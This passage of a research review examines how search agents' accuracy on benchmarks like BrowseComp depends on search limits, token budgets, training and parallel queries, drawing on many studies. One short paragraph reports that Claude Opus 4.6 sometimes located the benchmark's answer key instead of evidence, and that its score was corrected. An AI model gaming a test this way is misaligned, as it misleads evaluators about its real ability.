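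Most of the benefit of higher effort probably comes from finding more evidence. At high effort, the smaller model's searches returned nearly three times as much of the evidence as at low effort, and it could not have found those extra documents by reasoning longer about the first two sets of results. Finding the documents also seems to be the harder part for weaker models, since even Qwen3-32B answered 83.25% of the questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the marked documents. Better queries may have contributed as much to the increase in evidence as additional queries did.

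The stronger model also needs fewer searches. At medium effort, gpt-oss-120b made 9.6 searches and answered 37.6% of the questions correctly. The smaller model made 23.9 searches at high effort and found more of the evidence, but scored three percentage points lower. Someone willing to run only ten searches would do better to choose a stronger model than to run twenty-four with a weaker one.

Letting an agent open pages can raise its accuracy as much as many extra searches would. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open full documents instead of reading only snippets, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two documents per question and made only 1.4 more searches. If a person ran the agent's searches and pasted back only the snippets, the agent would miss that gain.

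### Training agents to search more

Developers can also train an agent to search more, usually in two stages. The model first learns to imitate example runs. It then attempts questions on its own, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the runs that earned a reward.

*MiroThinker* compares two versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent, one trained only by imitation and the other trained further with reinforcement learning. The second version made much longer runs on all four tests in the comparison, including BrowseComp, and its accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher on average. The MiroMind Team calls this "interactive scaling" and regards it as a third way to improve an agent, alongside a larger model and a longer context.

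Training rewarded the agent for correct answers in the right format, not for making more calls. Runs therefore probably grew longer because longer ones succeeded more often, which is some evidence that the extra searches helped. But training could also have improved the agent's queries and its reading of the results, and either improvement would raise accuracy in runs of any length. The MiroMind Team also acknowledges that some of the additional calls contributed little or repeated earlier ones.

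The DeepDive paper reports both tool calls and accuracy after each kind of training, which helps to separate the two effects. The developers trained the agent on either HotpotQA, an older set of questions that often need only a few simple searches, or much harder questions that they generated. The figures are for 266 BrowseComp questions.

| Training of QwQ-32B | Tool calls per question | Accuracy |
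|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| Imitation, HotpotQA | 20.2 | 4.9% |
| Imitation, harder questions | 32.7 | 7.5% |
| Imitation on harder questions, then reinforcement learning on HotpotQA | 33.2 | 9.2% |
| Imitation on harder questions, then reinforcement learning on harder questions | 36.3 | 12.0% |

On HotpotQA, imitation training multiplied the number of calls by thirteen but raised accuracy by only three points. On the Chinese questions, it raised the average from 1.2 calls to 11.1, and accuracy fell slightly, from 14.5% to 13.5%. The model had learned to search more often, but not how to make those searches useful. The final stage, reinforcement learning, raised accuracy from 7.5% to 12.0% with only about four more calls per question. Much of that gain must therefore have come from greater skill rather than from extra searches.

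Lu and colleagues also tried to discourage repetition. They measured the overlap between two queries as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. "Idaho state bird" and "Idaho state capital" share two of four distinct words, an overlap of 0.5. They averaged this over all pairs of queries in a run and subtracted a tenth of the result from the reward. With this penalty, the agent made about 14% fewer calls, and in the later part of training it was about 20% more accurate than without it.

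IterResearch gave smaller rewards for slower answers, which had a similar but weaker effect. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this reduced the average number of turns from 19.1 to 18.0, while accuracy across six tests rose from 48.3% to 49.1%. Accuracy on BrowseComp alone fell by a point. These results suggest that an agent can often do without some of its searches, as long as training removes the right ones.

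Lu and colleagues also ran DeepDive eight times on each of the 266 questions. A single run was right 12.0% of the time. Taking the most common of the eight answers raised accuracy to 18.8%, and taking the answer from the run with the fewest tool calls raised it to 24.8%. This last result seems at first to contradict the limit experiments.

Raising the limit improves accuracy, even though shorter runs were more often right. A run tends to be short when the agent quickly finds an answer that fits all the clues, and cutting off a long run doesn't make the agent find one sooner. Picking the shortest of eight runs also doesn't reduce the total work, since eight runs of about 36 calls each come to nearly 300 calls per question.

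### Budgets for frontier models

IterResearch, DeepDive and the gpt-oss models are weaker than the leading commercial systems. The evidence on stronger models is mostly about token limits, which cover everything the model reads and writes, including search results.

The broadest study is *More compute, more capability* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute ran frontier models with a range of token budgets and found that the token limits in standard tests often hide much of what a model can do. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Around 8% of the institute's own cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of ten million tokens or more.

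The number of tokens an agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent can therefore score low because it ran out of budget on hard tasks it could otherwise have done.

AISI names no web-search test among its results, so applying them to search takes some judgement. The gains from a larger budget seem greatest where an agent can check its own work, such as by running its code. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

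BrowseComp is closer to the coding tasks in this respect, because an agent can check a candidate answer against each clue and keep looking if any clue doesn't fit. A research report has no such check, so an agent writing one may gain less from being allowed more searches, though none of these experiments tested that.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports BrowseComp tests with different limits on the total number of tokens the model could use before it had to answer. The model summarised its earlier text whenever it reached 50,000 tokens, much as IterResearch rewrites its report. Accuracy rose meaningfully as the limit increased from one million to ten million tokens. On most questions the model stopped well short of the limit, so the gain came from a minority of very hard ones.

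Even the lowest of these limits, one million tokens, would hold nearly 400 sets of search results of the length used on BrowseComp-Plus, if each token counts once. The curve therefore gives little information about accuracy between five and fifty searches, the range that matters most to a person relaying them. It does show that an agent can still gain accuracy on hard questions by continuing long after most people would have given up.

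The design also avoids two problems with the earlier experiments. The model was told its limit, so it could plan for it, unlike IterResearch. Anthropic also sets the effort level and the token budget separately in its search tests, so an experimenter can change the budget without also telling the model to think harder. For BrowseComp, Anthropic turned off the model's extended reasoning because the model scored better without it. Most of the additional tokens probably went on searching and reading, although we can't tell from a token limit how many searches the model ran.

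Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 benefited from a larger token limit, but Sonnet 4.5, an older model, did not. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do. On its cybersecurity tasks, giving one recent model 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million raised the length of work it could reliably complete from about 40 minutes of a person's time to about four hours. Someone who tested only an older model could easily have concluded that more searching doesn't help.

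In a few runs, Claude Opus 4.6 found the benchmark's answers instead of evidence for them. Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% after identifying three more such cases.

Better models may also need fewer rounds to reach the same accuracy. At equal average token use, Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher than Opus 4.5. A more recent comparison by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, tests four models on BrowseComp with different search engines. It allows 1, 5 or 25 search turns, which is much closer to what a person could relay. On 11 August 2026 the best result was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine and a limit of 25 turns.

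That is higher than Opus 4.6 scored with up to ten million tokens. The two tests used different models and search engines, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the 89% depended on the later turns. But IterResearch scored only about 15% with 32 turns, so the older curves probably overstate how much a limit of a few dozen rounds would reduce the accuracy of the best current models.

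## When do further searches stop helping?

On BrowseComp-Plus, agents find most of what they will ever find in their first 20 to 25 searches. Later searches help them answer a minority of questions they would otherwise have missed, but most of these searches return nothing new. An agent that goes wrong early usually needs a different approach more than extra searches.

The most detailed evidence comes from Liu and Zhu's August 2026 comparison of six agents. All six used the same retriever and had a limit of 128 turns. People had marked the evidence documents, so Liu and Zhu could see what every search contributed.

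### Accuracy follows the evidence an agent finds

| Agent | Median searches | Gold documents found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 52.0% | 38.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19 | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 75.4% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 | 78.2% | 69.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 14 | 78.7% | 74.1% |

The most accurate agent ran the fewest searches, while the agent that ran the most had the lowest accuracy. Accuracy was almost unrelated to how much text an agent had accumulated by the end (r = 0.16, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one). It was almost perfectly related to evidence recall after 25 searches (r = 0.99).

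Six agents are very few for a correlation, and almost anything that strong models do better than weak ones would correlate with accuracy. The correlation stayed at 0.96 or above when Liu and Zhu resampled the questions and left out one agent at a time, but they treat it only as a description of these six agents.

Their comparison within questions is more convincing. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document (one that contains or implies the answer) and others did not. Agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Both groups faced the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap. The 2.2% rate also means that agents almost never answer these questions correctly from memory or by luck.

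The comparison doesn't show that agents always found the document before they suspected the answer. An agent that already suspects the answer can search for it by name and find the document that way. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't separate skill in writing queries from knowledge of the subject.

All six agents used the same retriever, so the differences in what they found must come from the queries they wrote. gpt-oss-120b nearly repeated its previous query 5.0% of the time, compared with at most 1.5% for the other agents. These repeats wasted only one or two searches per question, so they can't explain much of the gap. Kimi K2.6 changed direction in 70% of its moves, more than any other agent, so frequent changes of direction weren't a sign of weakness.

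The pattern held for the four agents that Liu and Zhu also tested on the live web. Accuracy correlated strongly with how often an agent had gathered sufficient evidence (r = 0.99) and barely with how many calls it made (r = 0.12). This is weaker support than the main experiment because there were no marked documents, so a language model judged whether the evidence was sufficient.

### When the evidence arrives

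Liu and Zhu divide each run into episodes, each consisting of one search and any pages the agent opens before the next search. An episode is productive if it returns a marked evidence document that the agent has not seen before. Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of episodes were unproductive. Most of these returned no evidence, and the rest returned only evidence the agent had already seen.

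That is less wasteful than it sounds. The average question has only 6.1 evidence documents, so at most about six of an agent's 20 searches can find a new one, and the other 70% will add nothing by this measure. At 32 searches, the share that must add nothing is about 80%. A search can also be useful without returning marked evidence, because the annotators marked only documents that support the right answer. For example, an agent might rule out Arizona by looking up the height of a building in Phoenix and finding that it doesn't fit the clue.

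About half of the evidence that agents had found by their 25th search came from the first five searches. After five searches, 28.8% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs and 51.9% of GLM 5.1's had returned a gold document. After 25 searches, this share was 4 to 10 percentage points below its final value for every agent, and the final values ranged from 59.6% to 86.0%. After 40 searches, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

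Liu and Zhu use these timings to estimate how much of their accuracy the agents would keep if they were limited to 20 searches. They counted a correct answer as kept if the agent had found its first gold document within the limit or had never found one. By this measure, the agents would keep 86.3% to 92.4% of their accuracy with 20 searches, and 97.0% to 99.8% with 40. An agent that normally answers 70% of the questions correctly would therefore score at most 60% to 65% with 20 searches.

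These are upper bounds, because Liu and Zhu did not stop any runs at 20. They assume that an agent which has found one gold document could go on to give the same answer. In practice, it might not recognise the document's importance until it had checked the other clues, or it might need a second document. A real limit can reduce accuracy far more. IterResearch lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy with a limit of 32 turns. A stronger model that is told its limit from the start should lose less than that, but probably more than Liu and Zhu estimate.

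### Evidence never found and evidence misused

A wrong answer can mean that the agent never found the decisive document, or that it found the document and still got the answer wrong. Liu and Zhu call the first a retrieval gap and the second a utilization gap. They classify a failed run as a utilization gap if its searches returned at least one gold document, and as a retrieval gap otherwise. Runs that end without an answer also count as failures.

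Retrieval gaps, where the agent hadn't found the document, made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors for five of the agents. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, as 52.0% of its errors were not retrieval gaps. DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost exactly as accurate as Kimi K2.6, but more of its errors were retrieval gaps, so the two agents may need different improvements. On the live web, 68% to 88% of errors were failures to gather enough evidence.

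Whether more searching can fix a retrieval gap depends on how far the agent has got. In 55% to 67% of these failures, the agent had found no evidence documents, even for the minor clues. Liu and Zhu conclude that such an agent needs to abandon its first hypothesis. In the remaining cases, it had found supporting documents but not the one with the answer, and a few more precise queries might have been enough.

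Utilization gaps also include two kinds of error. An agent may have every gold document and misread them, in which case further searching is unlikely to help, or it may have only some of the documents. In 43.2% of its utilization gaps, gpt-oss-120b had only some of them, so the rule understates how often that agent lacked evidence.

Tongyi DeepResearch did worse because it kept searching. It failed to finish some runs because its accumulated text grew too long, and in many of those runs it had already found a gold document. Search snippets made up 85% of that text. On average, it made 15 more searches after the last one that returned new evidence, and those searches used up the space it needed to finish.

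A given model will also get some questions wrong however much it searches. Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o all the marked evidence and no search tool, and it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1 did better in a similar test by Chen and colleagues, so the limit depends partly on the model that reads the documents. Some errors may only be differences in wording. About a fifth of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers were close in spelling to the correct one, and Liu and Zhu suggest that tidying the format would recover roughly that many. Their estimate is probably too high, because their measure would also treat "1986" as close to "1987".

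*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines where failed runs first went irreversibly wrong. The researchers used 300 questions from each of several tests and had GPT-4.1 and human experts label the failures. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failed runs went wrong while the agent was still choosing what to look for. On GAIA, about 6% did, and most failures came later, when the agent put its answer together. Once an agent had committed to a direction, its later searches tended to reinforce that direction even when it was wrong.

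The 78% is much higher than the share of failures in Liu and Zhu's study in which the agent found no evidence at all, which was roughly a quarter to two fifths. Both findings can be true, because an agent can easily find a document that supports one clue while pursuing the wrong candidate.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the best BrowseComp runs tested specific candidates and switched between them. Runs that tested specific candidates but rarely switched succeeded only 25% of the time, and runs that switched often without naming any succeeded 26%. So twenty more searches on the same candidate are likely to help less than a few on a new one.

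A different model can also supply the new direction. GLM 5.1 correctly answered 109 of Liu and Zhu's questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and Kimi K2.6 correctly answered 68 that GLM 5.1 got wrong. At least one of the two models was right on 82% of the questions, eight percentage points more than GLM 5.1 alone, although someone would still have to choose between their answers when they disagreed.

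### Hard questions make long runs

Several studies report that long runs are less accurate than short ones. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, describe AgentFounder-30B, an Alibaba agent that can make up to 128 tool calls. They ran it three times on each question in four tests and grouped the runs by length. Accuracy was generally higher in runs with fewer tool calls and averaged 17.5% in runs with more than 40 turns.

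The runs that went past 40 were mostly on questions the agent had failed to answer sooner, and it still got about one in six of them right. Stopping at 40 would have lost those correct answers, except where the agent already had the right one and was only checking it.

In one of Su and colleagues' examples, a long run succeeded. The question was which buyer at an air show placed equal numbers of firm orders and options, and the clues to the city were its museum, the Olympics and a "citywide nuisance". The agent took 50 steps, considered at least two other airlines, and correctly answered Riyadh Air. It still thought the nuisance was electric scooters, when the question's writers meant bedbugs.

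Long runs can look bad even when a higher search limit helps. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent faces 100 questions, 60 easy and 40 hard. It answers each easy question after 8 searches and gets 54 right. Among the hard questions, it can find 4 answers after 15 searches each and another 8 after 45 each. On the other 28, it searches until it reaches the limit and then answers wrongly.

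| Invented figures | Limit of 20 searches | Limit of 80 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions right, out of 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Hard questions right, out of 40 | 4 | 12 |
| All questions right, out of 100 | 58 | 66 |
| Total searches | 1,260 | 3,140 |

The higher limit raised the agent's accuracy by eight points compared with a limit of 20 searches, even though most of the longer runs failed. Of the 100 runs with the higher limit, 64 took 20 searches or fewer, and 58 of those (91%) were right. Only 8 of the 36 longer runs (22%) were right, but with a limit of 20, the agent would have got all 36 of those questions wrong.

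The lower limit preserves 58 of 66 correct answers, or 88%, which is within the range Liu and Zhu calculated for 20 searches. An agent can therefore keep most of its accuracy under a limit and still miss most of the hard questions it could otherwise have answered. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a larger token limit helped mainly on a minority of very hard questions.

The difficulty of the questions is only part of the explanation. Liu and Zhu also found that when agents disagreed on the same question, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. As with DeepDive's short runs, the likely reason is that an agent stops once it finds an answer that fits. Liu and Zhu therefore call a high search count a symptom of failure.

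Their timings support this reading. In wrong runs, the last new evidence arrived only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later than in correct runs, depending on the agent, but the agents then kept searching for 3.0 to 6.1 times as long. By the end, they had found 27% to 45% of the gold documents in wrong runs, compared with about 92% in correct runs. It is reasonable for an agent without the answer to continue, and it can't detect that further searches will find no new evidence.

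### The cost of each correct answer

Extra searches can raise accuracy but add few correct answers for the effort. In the invented example, the agent makes about 22 searches per correct answer with the lower limit. Raising the limit adds 1,880 searches and 8 correct answers, or 235 searches per additional correct answer. A program might run 235 searches for a few dollars, but few people would run that many by hand.

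Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, propose a measure of this cost called Tokens Per Correctness. For a set of questions, it is

TPC = Σ (g + 0.25x + 500s) / C

where g is the number of tokens the model writes on a question, x the number it reads, s the number of searches it makes, and C the number of questions it handles correctly. The weights roughly reflect commercial prices, so one search costs as much as writing 500 tokens.

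Half of their 1,188 questions have no proper answer, and the correct response is to say so or ask for clarification. Some, such as how many eggs tigers lay, rest on a false premise. Others ask about the future or leave out something essential. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state.

Xie and colleagues allowed OpenAI's o4-mini between 0 and 19 rounds of searching. On answerable questions, accuracy rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. On unanswerable questions, the model became steadily worse at declining to answer as it searched more. The cost per correct response rose throughout.

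The cost per correct answer can rise even when extra searches are helping, because it rises whenever the latest correct answers cost more than the average one. In the invented example, it more than doubles while accuracy improves. The levelling-off in accuracy is better evidence of over-searching, but the figure of seven doesn't apply to BrowseComp, because most of the answerable questions come from older, easier collections, and o4-mini could often answer them from memory.

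Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate at which models correctly declined the unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%. BrowseComp can't measure this drawback because all its questions have answers. Models that can keep searching are apparently more likely to find something that looks like an answer. People researching a real problem often don't know whether an answer exists, so they may be better off with a short search that ends in "I don't know" than a long one that ends in a confident answer.

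Telling a model to reason more had a similar effect. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and the cost per correct response nearly tripled.

### Making an agent continue

The most direct way to test whether agents stop too soon is to make them continue. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) did this on 100 BrowseComp questions in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*. Whenever an agent gave an answer, they gave it more tool calls and told it to explore other approaches before answering again. Raising the tool-call limit alone would still let the agent stop at any point.

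Raising the call limit alone did little for some models. When Zeng and colleagues allowed Qwen3-2507 50 calls instead of 15, it made only slightly more of them, and its accuracy sometimes fell. Forcing it to continue for several rounds of 15 extra calls raised its accuracy from 8% to 18%. For GLM-4.5, an older model related to the one Liu and Zhu studied, a single round more than doubled the number of calls and raised accuracy from 19% to 27%.

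Further rounds brought smaller gains, and eventually accuracy fell. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models struggle to reason coherently over very long runs. The instruction to look for alternatives may also contribute, since it can lead an agent to abandon a right answer. With only 100 questions, a fall of a few points could be chance, so the evidence that forcing further rounds helps at first is stronger than the evidence that it later hurts.

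This is consistent with the gains from higher limits, because an agent with a generous limit can search more on hard questions and stop early on the rest. Forcing adds searches to every question, including those the agent has already answered correctly. A person relaying searches can also be selective by asking for another round only when the answer leaves some clues unexplained.

Zeng and colleagues found that additional searches were more useful for checking answers. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 needed about 75 calls to find a candidate answer but only 18 to check one, because checking means testing a known name against each clue. When they ran the model 32 times per question, it found the right answer at least once for 67% of the questions, but its most common answer was right for only about 41%.

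Checking existing answers raised accuracy more than starting new runs did, and it took fewer calls. From a starting accuracy of 35.7%, about 100 extra calls for checking raised accuracy to 45%, while about 560 extra calls for new runs raised it to 40.8%.

The advantage of checking was smaller on GAIA, where GLM-4.5 needed 17 calls to find an answer and 11 to check it.

### Better steps instead of more of them

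Developers can also reduce the number of searches by making each one more useful. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, the MiroMind Team compares MiroThinker-1.7-mini with the earlier MiroThinker-1.5, which also has 30 billion parameters. Across five tests, the newer model performed 16.7% better on average and used about 43.0% fewer rounds. The number of rounds fell most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where the newer model used 61.6% fewer and performed 17.4% better.

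The team attributes the improvement to an extra stage of training on single steps, such as writing a first plan or deciding what to do after a particular set of results. The comparison shows that the number of searches a task takes can fall by nearly half from one version of an agent to the next. Because it was between two models rather than two search limits, it doesn't show that the older model searched too much for its ability, or that the newer one would gain nothing from more rounds.

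The team's larger system, MiroThinker-H1, adds a component that reviews individual steps as the agent works. This component prompts the agent to consider alternatives and gather feedback instead of taking whichever next step seems most likely. The developers tested it on 295 BrowseComp questions that MiroThinker-1.7 often failed. MiroThinker-1.7 scored 32.1% with an average of 1,185 steps, equivalent to almost four full attempts at its 300-turn limit. With the reviewing component, accuracy rose to 58.5% and the average fell to 211 steps.

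The developers chose these questions because they were hard for the system without the reviewer, which exaggerates the gain in accuracy. The fall in steps is probably also larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because MiroThinker-1.7 starts over whenever an attempt runs out of turns, and that would happen most often on the questions it fails. Still, nearly a thousand of its steps per question were evidently avoidable, and most of those went into repeating failed attempts.

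Even with better steps, more computation still helped. The full MiroThinker-H1 system scored 85.9% on BrowseComp with 16 times the basic amount of computation and 88.2% with 64 times, a gain of about one point for each doubling.

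## Do the searches have to come one after another?

Some do, but fewer than in the usual loop, where the agent makes one query per turn. When GPT-5 makes about three calls per turn instead of one, it answers at least as many BrowseComp questions correctly and takes roughly half as many turns or fewer. How much accuracy an agent would lose by writing every query before seeing any results is much less certain. The most direct test found only a small difference, but its questions were far easier than BrowseComp's.

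### Which queries can go into a batch?

The two example questions from Liu and Zhu differ greatly in how much their searches depend on earlier results. To find the bird, the searcher has to identify one US state. A model already knows the names of the states and which border Canada or Mexico, so it can write queries about tall buildings in Boise and in Phoenix before it has searched for anything. Kimi K2.6 tested its candidates one at a time and took 37 turns, but it could have sent many of the queries together, because a query about Phoenix doesn't need the results about Austin.

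Seeing some results first would still save queries. Seventeen states border Canada or Mexico, counting borders that run through water. Checking each against the other three clues in a single batch takes 17 × 3 = 51 queries. Checking only the building clue first takes 17. If three states fit, checking them against the remaining two clues takes 6 more, for a total of 23 over two rounds. Checking those two clues in separate rounds would save only about two more queries.

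The other question leads to a 2020 article through a chain of people. The searcher has to find an audio work from the Tribeca festival and identify its creators, then find out whom one of them interviewed, and then look for what that person wrote. Each name goes into the next query, so the searches need at least three or four rounds unless the model already remembers one of the names. Sending several queries at once can still help within a round, because there are several ways to word each query and several people to check. GLM 5.1 sent about two queries per turn even on this question.

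| Question | Agent | Searches | Turns | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article author | GLM 5.1 | 37 | 19 | Right |
| Article author | Kimi K2.6 | 90 | 90 | Wrong |
| State and bird | GLM 5.1 | 38 | 20 | Wrong |
| State and bird | Kimi K2.6 | 37 | 37 | Right |

An agent can take many more turns than a question needs. On the article question, 54 of Kimi K2.6's queries shared little wording with the previous query. The model was guessing at a game and a life skill that the question alluded to, trying "Animal Crossing" and "patience" among others. It could have written many of those guesses before its first search. They would still have failed if sent as a batch, but in far fewer rounds.

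GLM 5.1's mistake on the bird question shows that an agent can see its results and still not use them to correct itself. It had 20 chances to reject an Indian state that didn't fit. A batch of searches that tested every plausible region at once would probably have included Idaho, because the model would have had to list the candidates before settling on one.

Liu and Zhu compared agents answering the same question, across all 830 questions. Sending more queries per turn was the only search habit still associated with higher accuracy after controlling for the agent and how much evidence it had found. Accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in queries per turn. But the agents chose when to send several queries, and they may do so mostly when they already have a good plan. Kimi K2.6 was the second most accurate of the six agents while sending almost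 exactly one query per turn.

### Three calls at a time

In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) set the number of calls per turn themselves. Before each turn, their program told the model to make m or m + 1 calls if it needed any. The calls ran at the same time, and the model saw the results only when all of them were back. A call could be a Google search or a request to a second model, which read a page and extracted the information asked for.

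The main test used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on the first 100 BrowseComp questions. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of turns in brackets. The model had to stop and answer when it reached the turn limit.

| Calls per turn | Limit of 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns | 150 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% (9.7) | 55% (20.3) | 60% (31.9) | 66% (45.7) | 70% (49.8) |
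| 2 | 45% (9.6) | 62% (17.4) | 63% (26.5) | 68% (27.1) | 66% (26.2) |
| 3 | 48% (9.2) | 68% (16.0) | 66% (21.0) | 68% (23.8) | 73% (21.0) |
| 5 | 53% (9.1) | 65% (15.6) | 64% (18.4) | 60% (19.9) | not tested |
| 8 | 56% (10.0) | 67% (13.4) | 65% (15.7) | 63% (15.2) | not tested |

With three calls per turn and a limit of 25 turns, GPT-5 answered 68 questions correctly in an average of 16 turns. With one call per turn, it took an average of 45.7 turns to answer 66 correctly. The total number of calls was similar, about 45 to 60 with three per turn and about 45 with one. So most of the calls in the single-call runs didn't need to wait for the previous one. In one comparison by Lin and colleagues, making three calls per turn also cut the cost by about a third and the time per question from 25 minutes to 15.

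Extra calls per turn help most when the agent has few turns. With a limit of 10 turns, accuracy rose with each increase in calls per turn, from 44% with one to 56% with eight. With a limit of 100, eight calls per turn did slightly worse than one. With eight calls, GPT-5 stopped after about 15 turns on average, perhaps because so many results at once led it to answer too early. A gap of five points on 100 questions can easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that three calls per turn are better than two or five. The steady rise under the 10-turn limit is more convincing evidence that extra calls help.

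That column also shows that GPT-5 needed far more calls to reach similar accuracy when it made them together instead of in sequence. Making one call at a time, it answered 55% of the questions correctly with roughly 20 calls over 20 turns. With eight calls per turn, it answered 56% correctly in 10 turns, but made more than 70 calls, nearly four times as many.

Lin and colleagues also varied the number of calls per turn within a run. Starting with three, then dropping to two after turn 25 and one after turn 50, scored six points higher than making three throughout. Starting with one and rising to three did worst. It makes sense to search widely while there are many candidates and narrowly once there is one lead to follow. But runs with three calls per turn averaged fewer than 25 turns, so for most questions the falling schedule was probably identical to the constant one, and some of the six-point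 difference may be luck.

Splitting a question into separate searches may be one of several reasons accuracy improved. For a question about football matches between 1990 and 1994, the single-call agent put the referee's nationality, the yellow cards, the substitutions and the years into one query, which returned little of use. The parallel agent sent separate queries about two named Brazilian referees, one for each World Cup in the period, and neither query depended on the other.

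Duplicate calls can also expose errors. On a question about tuition fees at Virginia Tech, the page reader failed to load a document and made up its contents. The single-call agent accepted the invented answer. The parallel agent asked for the information in several ways, got inconsistent answers and looked elsewhere. Lin and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so they show how parallel calls can help but not how often each cause matters.

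Some models benefit less than GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 38% to 39% with three calls per turn, while its average number of turns fell from 78.0 to 52.5. A Qwen3 model went from 8% to 11%, but took nearly three times as many turns as before.

### SMTL: planning first, then searching in parallel

SMTL, the agent in *Search More, Think Less*, also makes several calls per turn. The plan it draws up before its first search resembles a batch of queries, but the agent receives new results after every turn and regularly revises the plan.

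When the limit rose from 100 turns to 300, SMTL's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from about 44% (the paper gives both 43.6% and 44.6%) to 48.6%. Its average run grew from 60 turns to 151, but it still made about three and a half calls per turn, so the gain came from additional rounds. On GAIA, whose questions tend to need shorter searches, the same increase raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

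With the lower limit, SMTL was slightly more accurate than MiroThinker v1.0, which scored 41.2% with about as many calls but more than three times as many turns. SMTL compares less well with Tongyi DeepResearch, which scored 43.4% with about 15 more turns but a third as many calls. All three agents have about 30 billion parameters, but their developers trained them differently, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about parallel calls than the tests on GPT-5.

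An agent can also get more from each round by asking for more results per query, which gives it more to read but doesn't require more rounds. With the higher limit, raising the number of results from 4 to 8 improved SMTL's accuracy from 43.8% to 47.0%, and going up to 20 brought smaller gains.

### Letting a program send the independent searches

*OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide which searches can run together. The agent writes a short program that sends all the queries it can already write, merges the results, fetches pages and returns selected passages. The agent reads those passages, then either answers or writes another program.

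They compared OpenAI's Codex agent using this library with the same agent using its built-in web search. On 169 BrowseComp questions, the agent was 85.2% accurate with the library and 82.3% without it, and it took 30% less time with the library. The two versions differed on only 23 questions, of which the library version got 14 right and the standard version 9, so chance could easily explain the gain in accuracy. The two versions also used different search services, which may account for some of the time saved. There is no sign that grouping the independent searches made the answers worse.

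Searches are easiest to group when the task is to collect many similar facts. Liu, Mao and colleagues also used WideSearch, a test in which agents gather information into tables. One task asked for six monthly labour statistics for Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi over six months. The agent first sent a batch of searches to find which official data series existed. It then examined the sources, fetched the data in batches and produced a table of 24 rows. Adding ten more states would mean more requests but hardly any more rounds. Over the 166 WideSearch tasks, the library version took about 30% less time but scored slightly lower, at 59.8% against 60.6%.

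### Eight whole runs side by side

Another way to search in parallel is to run the whole agent several times on the same question and choose among the answers. Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, ran five models eight times per question. On BrowseComp-Plus, a single run of Tongyi DeepResearch was right 51.6% of the time. Taking the most common of the eight answers raised accuracy to 62.0%. At least one of the eight was right on 74.2% of the questions, which is the most any method of choosing among them could achieve.

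Their own method reached 71.1%. It gives more weight to an answer when the text that presents it closely matches a document the agent retrieved. For each run, the weight is

w = max over d of |A ∩ d| / |A|

where A is the set of distinct words in the final answer text and d is the set of words in one of the retrieved documents. If 16 of the 20 distinct words in an answer appear in the best-matching document, the weight is 0.8. The method then adds up the weights for each answer. Suppose that two runs say Oslo, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and a third says Bergen with 0.8. Bergen wins by 0.8 to 0.7, although most of the runs said Oslo.

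The method helps most when few of the runs are right. On the 122 questions where only one or two of the eight runs had the correct answer, it chose that answer 84.4% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a method that uses the model's own confidence. Confidence is a poor guide here because models assign high confidence to words they copy from a retrieved document, even when the document is irrelevant. When the new method failed, it was usually because a run had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

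The gains depend on the model. GLM 5.1 rose from 57.8% to 78.9% on the live-web BrowseComp questions, while Kimi K2.5 rose only from 80.0% to 81.3% on BrowseComp-Plus.

The eight runs don't depend on one another, so they can happen at the same time, but within each run the model still reads the results of one search before it writes the next. This agent averaged 28 searches per run in Liu and Zhu's tests. At that rate, eight runs would make 224 searches and take as many rounds as the longest run. Running the agent eight times can therefore improve the answer, but it doesn't reduce the number of rounds.

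Separate runs also can't share what they find. If one run identifies the interviewer in the article question, the other seven still have to do it themselves. When a single agent makes several calls in one turn, all the results go back to the same model, which can use any of them in its next query.

### One long query against twenty-two short ones

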